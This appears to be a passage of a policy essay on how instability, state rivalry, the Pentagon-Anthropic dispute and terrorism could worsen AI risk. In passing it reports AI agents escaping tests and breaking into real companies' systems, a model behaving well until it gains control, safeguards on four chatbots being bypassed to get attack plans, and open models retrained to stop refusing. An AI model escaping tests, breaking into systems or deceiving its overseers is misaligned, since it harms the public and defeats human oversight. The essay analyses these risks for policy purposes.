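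This pressure might not lead to safer AI. A law requiring a human driver in every truck would protect Theusch's job, but it wouldn't reveal whether a new model can break into a power grid. A long fight over jobs could also delay a law on testing, because legislators have limited time. Voters may also blame foreigners for job losses. Edelman found that more than a third of people want fewer foreign companies in their country even if prices rise and choice shrinks. If a government responded by blaming a rival country, it would find it harder to agree with that country on AI limits.

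But job losses could also help careful rules pass. About as many Americans want the government to protect workers as want it to keep AI under human control. A bill that combined retraining and income support with compulsory AI testing might attract people who would not campaign for testing alone. There is no good evidence yet on whether AI job losses lead more often to careful rules or to scapegoating.

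### Courts and legislatures

Whoever controls a powerful AI system is easier to restrain if courts and legislators can intervene. A court can order an agency to stop using AI for illegal surveillance, and a legislature can demand to know who has access to a secret model. If these checks are weak, a leader can misuse a system that works as its designers intended.

Nord and colleagues work with V-Dem, a research project that rates the world's political systems using the judgements of more than 4,200 experts. Its index of liberal democracy runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive. The American score fell by 24 per cent in 2025, to 0.57, the largest one-year drop in data going back to 1789, and the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179.

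Congress weakened much more than the courts did. The rating for legislative limits on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the rating for judicial limits fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The experts' rating of oversight of the executive, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. At that level, Congress is unlikely to investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the administration.

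Amodei proposes letting the government block risky training. That power would be fairly safe if a hostile congressional committee could question every use of it, but if Congress were passive, a president could more easily use it to punish a company that had refused a request.

The V-Dem scores are expert judgements, and experts who dislike a president may rate the whole system too harshly. But the index may also have missed some of the decline, because V-Dem reassesses elections only in election years. The 2025 score still used ratings from the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues describe as free and fair. Whatever the exact size of the fall, relying on Congress to supervise AI is riskier than it was in 2023.

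The decline extends beyond the United States. V-Dem counts 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic, and 74 per cent of the world's people now live in autocracies. As advanced AI spreads, more of the governments that acquire it will face few checks on their power at home.

### Measuring a country's readiness

A government that wants to prepare for AI needs to know where it is weak. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this for one country and one danger at a time. The framework separates a society's vulnerability from its ability to respond to harm and to reduce future danger. The paper applies it to Australia, and the table gives some of the figures for the danger of people using AI for hacking.

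| Part of the framework | What it covers | Australian evidence on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that expose people to harm | Attacks on 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | Means of responding just after an attack | A national response centre that works around the clock, and 1.8 million software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub |
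| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures to reduce the danger | 70% of businesses take preventive measures, but only 15% of government bodies met the required practices in 2024 |
| Transformative capacity, a part of adaptive capacity | Lasting changes in how society protects itself | Software that lets businesses feed data into a national threat-sharing system |

The 15 per cent result is the most useful because it identifies something a minister can fix. The proxy for coping capacity is weaker because most GitHub developers are not security specialists.

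Gandhi and colleagues didn't combine the figures into a score, and they had no baseline for how resilient a country ought to be. Any score would depend heavily on the weights, so a minister could pick weights that made the country look ready. If the two adaptive figures count equally, Australia gets 42.5 out of 100. It gets about 29 if government bodies count three times as much as businesses, and about 56 if businesses count three times as much as government bodies.

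An AI company could use such an assessment when deciding how to release a model that is good at hacking. Gandhi and colleagues suggest adjusting safeguards, such as which requests a model refuses, to each country's vulnerability. This would work badly for hacking, because people can attack Australia just as easily from another country. Giving Australian security teams the model some weeks before its public release would probably help more.

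The framework is of little use yet for the largest dangers. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI but left it out because the definitions were not ready. National statistics are also limited, because *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) found that published indicators largely fail to measure whether institutions correct their mistakes. For example, a regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them.

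Simons and colleagues have adapted the framework to companies and tried it on Microsoft's public documents. A company makes society more vulnerable when its AI agents become part of critical infrastructure, and helps society cope when it gives customers tools to detect failures. They mention the objection that talk of resilience can shift responsibility from the companies that create a danger to the people who must live with it. It makes sense to reduce the harm from a danger like hacking as well as to prevent it, but this approach makes much less sense for a catastrophe from which nobody could recover.

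### Could instability help?

Crises sometimes lead to better government. After an economic crisis began in Sri Lanka in 2019, mass protests drove President Gotabaya Rajapaksa from office in 2022, ending 20 years of rule by one family. Voters chose a president from outside the traditional parties in 2024, and by 2025 the new government was working on anti-corruption reforms. Nord and colleagues give Sri Lanka its highest democracy score ever.

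In Ecuador, by contrast, democracy had been recovering, but violence from organised crime rose, the government responded with harsh measures, and the recovery is now reversing. These two cases show that a crisis can lead to either result, but not which is more common. Sri Lanka's reforms came about six years after its crisis began. If advanced AI is three years away, a similar crisis today would bring the disruption before then but few of the benefits.

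Small shocks within the AI industry are more promising. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped a test led Anthropic to search its own records and find similar cases. The most useful kind of crisis may be an accident that frightens people without doing lasting damage, though it would be irresponsible to plan one.

A more serious objection is that stability also protects bad governments. A dictator with advanced AI might stay in power indefinitely, and a very stable world would then be a terrible one. This is conjecture, because no ruler has yet had such technology. Long-lasting regimes have often fallen. Botswana's ruling party was voted out in 2024 after nearly six decades in power, and Montenegro's in 2020 after nearly three. But a ruler whose AI systems could replace disloyal officials and soldiers might never have to accept an election loss. Stability is therefore worth protecting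 only if it lets people remove their leaders peacefully.

Instability might also slow AI down and leave more time for safety research, but the evidence for this is poor. American technology companies still spent heavily on AI data centres in 2025, when V-Dem recorded the largest fall in American democracy. A financial crash would be more likely than political decline to slow AI, because investors would have less money for data centres. But it would also shrink the fortunes that pay for much of the independent safety research, so the extra time might be less productive.

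### How AI affects stability

AI already affects the social conditions that shape decisions about it. In Edelman's survey, 54 per cent of people on low incomes expected generative AI to leave them behind. Of all respondents, 37 per cent said its growing use was one of the events that had most affected their trust over five years. Data centres became an issue in the American midterm campaigns. AI systems can also change political opinions in open conversation, for better or worse.

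A correlation between social stability and AI safety is hard to interpret. If researchers find that low-trust countries have worse AI policies, the distrust may have caused the bad policies, or harm from badly regulated AI may have caused the distrust.

The two effects could also reinforce each other. As an illustration, say an AI scandal lowers trust in government by 10 points, and every 10 points lost leads, through weaker rules and further accidents, to a loss of another 4. The total loss is then

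10 + 4 + 1.6 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

If the government halves the knock-on effect, for example by investigating the accident openly and compensating the victims, the total loss falls to 12.5 points. But if every 10 points lost led to another 10 or more, trust would keep falling until something else stopped it. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

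## How could war and rivalry between states make AI go badly?

Rivalry between states can make AI more dangerous even if nobody fights, because it gives governments reasons to hurry and to refuse to cooperate on safety. Tension between the United States and China is already affecting decisions about AI. A war between great powers (countries with global interests and the military strength to defend them) may never happen, but it would add pressure to use AI systems that nobody has tested properly, and the winner might then use AI to make its values permanent.

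### Tension without war

Stephen Clare, who studied great-power conflict at Founders Pledge, explained in 2022 how tension between states could by itself raise the danger from AI. Hostile countries find it harder to agree on limits. America and Russia, for example, reportedly held up a strong treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. Countries that expect a war also take bigger risks to get new weapons before their rivals.

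Clare didn't think at the time that military AI was an arms race, because it took up so little of military budgets. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research in 2020 at $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. By January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, was calling it a race. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, sent commanders a strategy memo headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him as writing that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

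This is close to Christiano's 2013 scenario in which people trying to win a war run a less safe system, except that America and China are at peace. An officer who wants another month of testing now knows from the memo that the Secretary would rather not wait, though the memo isn't evidence of what commanders have deployed.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how much safety competing teams would give up for speed. Each team in their model has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first advanced AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

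A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both start at 90 per cent safety, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team cuts its safety by 1 percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about 1 point. Winning is worth 0.9 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.009. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster is now 1 point higher, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and the other team does the same.

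They keep cutting until safety reaches 50 per cent, where the gain equals the cost, and the chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. Both teams are worse off. Each could expect a payoff of 0.5 if both were perfectly safe, but gets only 0.25. With n teams, safety settles at

s = µ / (e × n)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than that. Halving the hostility would therefore make both teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster in this case and in others, calculated from the paper's formulas.

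| Teams | Hostility (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk always falls when teams are less hostile to each other or when skill matters more. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

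It is more surprising that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Call the lead Δ. To overtake a leader running at safety s, the second team would have to run at just under s − Δ, so it could expect a payoff of about s − Δ from winning. It could expect s(1 − e) from letting the leader win. It will stay behind only if

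s ≤ Δ / e

A leader that is 0.25 ahead of a rival with e = 1 can therefore maintain only 25 per cent safety without being overtaken. If e were 0.5, it could maintain 50 per cent. The danger is greatest when the lead is small and the rivals are bitter enemies.

### Does the model fit AI in 2026?

AI companies trade safety for speed, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause and blamed competition. They also know roughly how capable their rivals are, because companies release their AI systems and publish test results, although each keeps some systems private. But safety and speed conflict less than in the model, because customers want AI that follows instructions, so some safety work also helps a company compete.

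The assumption that only the winner of an AI race can cause a disaster is unrealistic. Models from more than one company broke into outside systems in 2026, so the safety of the company in second place matters too. The assumption would be more realistic if the first very advanced AI gave its owner an irreversible lead, which could happen if AI takes over AI research.

The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. But a president who thinks the danger is small will accept less safety than the formula predicts. Hostility also depends on who the rival is. An American company may mind losing to a Chinese company much more than losing to another American one, and the US government almost certainly does.

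For these reasons, the model is more useful for showing which changes would help than for its percentages, which aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and making agreements that let teams stop undercutting each other.

Such agreements need inspectors, who might do harm by revealing how close the race is. The benefit of an enforceable limit is probably much larger than this harm. Inspectors could also reduce the harm by reporting only whether a country is keeping to the limit, and not how good its best model is.

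### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest evidence of military pressure on an AI company's safety rules is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, described in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

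In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance, because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use a law that compels companies to supply the government.

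Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws meant to protect the government from suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage.

The two designations went to different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model.

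On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

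The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for buying AI from another company, but not for trying to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. Elected governments should decide how to fight wars, and a general can't plan around terms that a company might change. But Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

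The unpredictability of AI doesn't clearly favour the Pentagon either. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one judge in the majority called AI "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. But if nobody can predict what a model will do, that is also a reason not to let it choose whom to kill.

Rivalry with other states explains the Pentagon's demand better than it explains the penalties. Hegseth put the requirement for "any lawful use" in the same January memo that described military AI as a race. Judge Lin concluded that the government imposed the penalties to make an example of a critic, which a government could want to do even without a foreign rival.

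Either way, the government made two safety limits expensive for Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Other companies considering similar limits now have a strong financial reason to drop them quietly. A regulator that wants companies to be careful has to penalize recklessness instead.

### What America and China have agreed

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. At the first meeting, Xi urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The main result was an agreement to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes only a continued dialogue and a promise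 to discuss how to notify each other of incidents.

In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi again called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" but did not say what these would be. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC after the trip that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

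The promise about military decisions is worth little so far. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour from an AI-written list is still taking part in the decision, and neither country can check what happens in the other's command centres. Xi's calls for cooperation are also weak evidence that he would accept strict limits, because a country that is behind in a race benefits if everyone slows down, whatever it thinks about safety. Inviting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much better evidence.

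The United States and China could benefit from a channel for reporting AI incidents even if they don't trust each other. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for a deliberate attack. A call explaining the accident could prevent retaliation, especially if the American company helped to repair the damage. But American officials can pass on only what they know, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover a break-in by one of its models. The channel would work much better if the law required companies to monitor their models and report incidents quickly.

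### Chip controls

America has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. One reason to support the restrictions is that, in the race model, a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions without being overtaken. Having fewer chips should slow China down and so widen America's lead.

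But the controls may also make the rival more hostile. If they increase America's lead from 0.25 to 0.3 but raise hostility from 0.5 to 0.75, the level of safety America can maintain falls from 50 to 40 per cent. The controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase hostility, and nobody has a good measure of either.

America would also have to use its lead to work on safety. That seems unlikely under a president who opposes a slowdown and a Secretary of War who prefers speed to better alignment. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik guessed that slower American progress in military technology would make other countries hurry less, because America tends to set the pace.

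Chip controls would be much more valuable as part of a bargain. America could offer to sell China more chips if China accepted inspections of the largest data centres, and could stop the sales if inspectors found a violation. The controls would lose this value if they led China to build a chip industry that no longer needed American permission, which is a reason to try for a bargain soon.

### How likely is a great-power war?

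Clare estimated the risk of war between the United States, China, India and Russia. He put the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35 per cent, and the chance of one deadlier than the Second World War at about 10 per cent. He put the chance of a war that kills everyone at between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

These figures are uncertain partly because the great powers have avoided a world war since 1945. That could mean war has become less likely, perhaps because of trade, democracy or nuclear weapons. It could also be luck, since very large wars were always rare. Clare leaned towards luck but gave each explanation at least a 30 per cent chance.

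He then estimated a 1 to 2 per cent chance of existential catastrophe through great-power conflict by 2100. Over 99 per cent of the risk in his model comes from weapons nobody has invented yet. He multiplied three probabilities and gave separate figures for a century with a great-power war and one without.

| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops a transformative new weapon | Over 50% | Over 50% |
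| Someone deploys it | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Its use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

If the chance of such a weapon is 50 per cent and the other figures are at the middle of their ranges, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.7 per cent without a war and 3.2 per cent with one. Weighting these by the 35 per cent chance of war gives about 1.5 per cent, in line with Clare's total. But the ranges are very wide, so the estimate with a war runs from less than 0.1 per cent using the low figures to almost 9 per cent using the high ones.

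Other routes to disaster matter far less in the model. Clare thought a large nuclear exchange had perhaps a 5 per cent chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. He estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a war would leave survivors too weak to withstand a second disaster.

Some of the academics Clare consulted disliked the model, pointing out that it leaves out smaller states, which may build dangerous weapons or draw the great powers into a war, and feedback such as new weapons making rivals more afraid. Clare accepted this and expected further research to change some of his figures tenfold. His total also covers many kinds of weapons, including biological ones, so it is not an estimate of the danger from military AI.

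For AI, the most important thing missing from Clare's calculation is tension between the great powers. He left it out because he was too uncertain about its effects, which could even be good on balance. But tension is likely to matter sooner than war. If his 35 per cent chance of a great-power war is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the chance in any three-year period is only about 1.6 per cent. So if advanced AI arrives within three years, it will probably arrive when the great powers are tense but still at peace. A race to build it could make war more likely than this average, but that would also be an effect of tension.

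Toby Ord's estimate is similar. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six and guessed that great-power war accounted for about a tenth of that, or about 1.7 percentage points. Clare knew Ord's work, so the two estimates aren't independent. Ord warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post, questions whether anyone can be even that precise.

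Ord has since become more worried about nuclear war. His book put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at one in 1,000, and called a great-power war in the same decade "almost unthinkable". In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), he said the nuclear risk had risen, but gave no new number. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals could not be renewed beyond February 2026. A foundation that had supplied about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace had also withdrawn. He also thought the growing race between AI companies was bad, but that better government policy partly made up for it.

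### What a war would change

War makes delay more harmful. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to release an AI system, delay was a tenth as harmful as a dangerous fault, so the company should wait if the chance of a fault was above 10 per cent. If a country is losing a war and delay is 60 per cent as harmful as a fault, a general should deploy the system even if it has a 50 per cent chance of being faulty. More reliable test results would not change this decision unless they were very alarming.

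Armies have their own reasons to test weapons, because an unreliable weapon can kill the soldiers using it. This pressure helps catch faults that appear in ordinary use, but it works badly for an AI system that obeys orders for months and then behaves differently once it has more control, since a commander would see only the months of good service.

War can also weaken the checks on a government's decisions. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". They gave the conflict as a reason, though they might have ruled the same way in peacetime.

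The American military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in its conflict with Iran this year and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Iran is much weaker than America. In a war with China, American commanders would face a stronger enemy with AI of its own, and they might feel that they couldn't wait for a person's approval.

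### The order after a war

The winners of large wars often decide how the world works afterwards. Five of the victors of the Second World War still hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. A country that won a war with the help of advanced AI might keep its position for much longer. It could watch everyone for signs of dissent, and AI systems might enforce its leaders' wishes after they died.

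Clare thought a great-power war was very unlikely to lead to permanent global totalitarianism. Given such a war, he put the chance of a global totalitarian takeover at 1 per cent, and the chance that the resulting regime would become truly permanent also at 1 per cent, which makes one in 10,000 overall. He counted a regime as permanent only if there was no variation in values anywhere and no hope of any.

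Both figures look low if the war involves advanced AI, because AI could replace disloyal soldiers and officials and help a regime survive its founder's death. If each probability were 10 per cent, the risk would be one in 100, a hundred times higher. There is no good evidence for either figure, but this route deserves more attention than it gets in the original model.

Peaceful countries also face a dilemma. If one cuts its military budget to calm a rival, war becomes less likely, but the rival is more likely to win if war comes anyway. Clare gives the example of the 1930s, when more British and American military spending might have made war more likely but would also have helped to defeat Hitler. In his model, new weapons pose a much larger risk than permanent dictatorship, so reducing the chance of war is nearly always the better choice. The choice becomes harder if permanent dictatorship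 is a hundred times more likely than he thought. An agreement that limits both sides equally avoids the dilemma if each can detect cheating.

A government that expects its rival to gain permanent control through AI might start a war while it still has a chance. This gives a country that is ahead in AI another reason to promise, in ways that others can verify, that it won't use AI to dominate them.

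### Could rivalry make AI safer?

Clare also suggested that rivalry might reduce risk, because countries that fear attack build defences, and some of these protect against accidents too. For example, fear of Chinese hackers gives America a reason to secure its power grid, which would also make it harder for an escaped AI agent to break in. But military rivalry is less likely to produce defences against a country's own AI systems. A general who fears a foreign attack wants those systems to have more access and fewer restrictions, which makes them more dangerous if they are badly aligned.

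The other possible benefit is that rival countries may choose different policies, so a single mistake is less likely to affect all of them. Clare pointed out that COVID-19 could have been worse if every country had copied a policy like America's.

This argument depends on whether the harm stays within the countries that made the mistake. Suppose two groups of countries each have a 10 per cent chance of choosing a disastrous AI policy. If they share one policy, there is a 10 per cent chance that both suffer. If they choose independently and each group's mistake harms only itself, the chance that both suffer is 1 per cent. But if either group's mistake would harm the whole world, choosing independently raises the chance of a global disaster from 10 to 19 per cent.

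It is therefore useful for countries to have different rules on AI in schools or hospitals, because they can copy what works elsewhere, but such differences are dangerous for the most powerful systems. An AI that escapes human control in one country can reach the others through the internet. Two rivals that both neglect safety to keep up with each other may end up with similar rules anyway.

### A war over Taiwan

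Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. A war there could destroy the factories or cut them off, and AI companies would struggle to replace the lost chips. Some people who want more time for safety research might see the shortage as a benefit.

The delay could be long. If advanced AI were three years away, with half of the progress towards it coming from new chips and half from better software, stopping deliveries would halve the rate of progress and AI would take six years. Companies could win back some of that time by moving chips from serving customers to research. If half of their chips now serve customers, this would double the computing power for research. At the rate of growth in Gan's example, that would make up for about six months without deliveries.

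But the extra years would be worth much less than three years of peace. Safety research needs the same chips, and a government at war would want them for weapons and intelligence. America and China would no longer be talking about AI, and companies would find it very hard to refuse the Pentagon's requests. The fighting could also kill enormous numbers of people and might become nuclear. A government that wants to slow AI down can instead limit how many chips its companies use for training, which does far less harm and is easier to reverse.

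Taiwan's chip factories may also help to keep the peace, because China's economy would suffer if a war destroyed them. Chip controls weaken this effect by limiting how many of Taiwan's best chips China can buy, so China would lose less if the factories were destroyed.

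## How could terrorism make AI go badly?

Terrorism baffled Yudkowsky more than anything else Christiano listed in 2013. Terrorism here means violence by people outside government who hope to frighten others into political change. Yudkowsky objected that terrorists would never have more funding and smarter researchers working on advanced AI than organisations like MIT or Google. That still looks right, because no terrorist group has a budget close to that of a leading AI company.

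But the objection rules out only terrorists building advanced AI themselves. They could also use AI that a company built, provoke a government into worse decisions about AI, or attack the people who develop it. None of these requires good AI researchers. The attacks of 11 September 2001 took 19 hijackers and about half a million dollars, and they led the United States into a war in Afghanistan that lasted almost 20 years.

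### Using AI that other people built

The Washington think tank CSIS predicts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools. It expects the effect to build gradually.

Some attackers already seem to use chatbots. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports that investigators said the suspects in the 2025 bombing of a Palm Springs fertility clinic had used a chatbot to research the attack. In August, Montreal police arrested a teenager over a suspected plan to attack a school and alleged that AI may have played a part in the planning, according to *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, from the research centre ICCT. It remains unclear whether AI enabled people in such cases to do anything they couldn't have done otherwise.

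Safeguards don't reliably stop this kind of use. Fox News (2026) reported in November that federal investigators had got past the protections on four major AI platforms and obtained detailed attack plans in under 12 hours. *American AI Models Could Be Turned Against U.S.* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the chatbots' answers could help someone plan violence or attacks on economic institutions. The test shows that a determined user can get answers, but not that the plans would work or that a search engine would have been much less useful.

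AI companies have worried especially about biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. But attackers need practical skill as well as advice to make and use chemical or biological weapons, which is why al-Qaeda never demonstrated a serious capability despite investing heavily in them in the 1990s and early 2000s.

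Hacking differs from biology because an AI agent can do the work itself. During tests in 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real companies' systems, although nobody had meant them to. Small groups will therefore probably gain more from AI in hacking than in biology, and sooner. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but this can also cause problems. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) mentions recent software outages in aviation and banking that reportedly came from hasty repairs to weaknesses AI had found.

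Even modest help from AI could matter if it reaches enough people. The expected number of attackers is N × p, where N is the number of people able to carry out an attack and p is the share of them who would. If 10,000 people have the skill and one in a million would use it, the expected number is 0.01. If AI gives that skill to 10 million people, the expected number rises to 10. Nobody knows the true figures, but the example shows why AI that only makes amateurs competent could be more dangerous than AI that makes experts slightly better.

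Openly released models make misuse harder to prevent. A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and call the police. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can run a private copy and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Safeguards on closed models therefore mostly delay misuse. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open one matches it in September, governments have eight months to prepare.

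A small group could also cause a loss of control on purpose. It would need only a copy of a powerful enough AI system, stolen or downloaded, and the ability to remove the system's restrictions. This is conjecture, because no system that anyone can download today seems capable of taking control from people. But it is the most direct answer to Yudkowsky, since the best-funded researchers would already have done the difficult work of building the system.

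### How common are attacks?

Terrorism killed 5,582 people worldwide in 2025, 28 per cent fewer than the year before, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026). Incidents fell to 2,944. In Western countries deaths rose from about 15 to 57, which was only 1 per cent of the world total.

These figures are a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe, because a single attack can kill more people than years of ordinary attacks. The September 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, more than half as many as terrorism killed in all of 2025.

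The *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing* attributes 93 per cent of fatal attacks in the West over the past five years to people acting alone, who were three times as likely as groups to carry out an attack successfully. One plausible reason is that accomplices talk or turn out to be informers. A chatbot could give a lone attacker some of the expertise of a group without that risk. But a company can search the records of its commercial chatbot, so using one could still expose the attacker. Open models are another reason to worry because an attacker can run one on their own computer, leaving the company no records to search.

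### What America did after September 2001

The American response to the 2001 attacks shows how quickly a frightened government can act, and how long the results can last.

| Measure | Time after the attacks | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation for Use of Military Force | Congress passed it in 3 days | Let the president attack those he judged responsible, and anyone who harboured them | It had no expiry date, and presidents still relied on it two decades later |
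| Patriot Act | The president signed it after 45 days | Widened surveillance and access to private records | Congress made most of its temporary powers permanent in 2006 |
| Department of Homeland Security | The president signed the law after 14 months | Merged 22 agencies into one department | It still exists |

The Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to one. The government later used one of the act's temporary powers to secretly collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The power didn't lapse until 2020, more than 18 years after the September 11 attacks.

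Stronger cockpit doors were a sensible part of the response because they fixed a specific weakness, making the same kind of hijacking much harder without threatening anyone's liberty. But the surveillance powers were broad enough that officials could find new uses for them.

"Fusion centers", where American police agencies share intelligence, also spread after 2001 as part of the effort to stop al-Qaeda. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a confidential bulletin that one of these centres sent out in December 2025. The centre had been watching people who complained about AI online. It warned that extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres, and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning legally protected protest, as an indicator of risk. Its evidence included a Facebook meme and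 references to the science fiction novel *Dune*. The centre admitted that it had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area.

### What would an attack involving AI change?

Congress was able to pass the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 11 attacks partly because officials already wanted many of its provisions. After an attack involving AI, leaders would probably also adopt proposals that already existed. Some of these are good, such as the law Amodei has outlined on outside testing and risky training, and the parts of California's SB-53 that Congress could copy. Others are worse, such as the Pentagon's demand for AI without the supplier's restrictions.

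Another proposal would designate AI as "critical infrastructure", like dams and hospitals. Boguslaw reports that industry groups have spent months pushing for this, and that the advocacy organisation Americans for Responsible Innovation called for it in August. The designation would let AI companies and federal police exchange more information about American citizens, and Boguslaw's sources expect it mainly to increase surveillance of AI's critics. There is a real case for protecting systems that banks and power companies depend on, but a law that covers threats to data centres should define a threat narrowly enough to exclude angry speech at a planning meeting.

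The response would also depend on whom people blamed. If the attacker had used an open model, legislators might ban the release of such models, which would reduce misuse but leave fewer people in control of AI. If a company had ignored its own testers' warnings, compulsory testing would be the obvious remedy. If a foreign group had used a Chinese model, the president might speed up the development of military AI.

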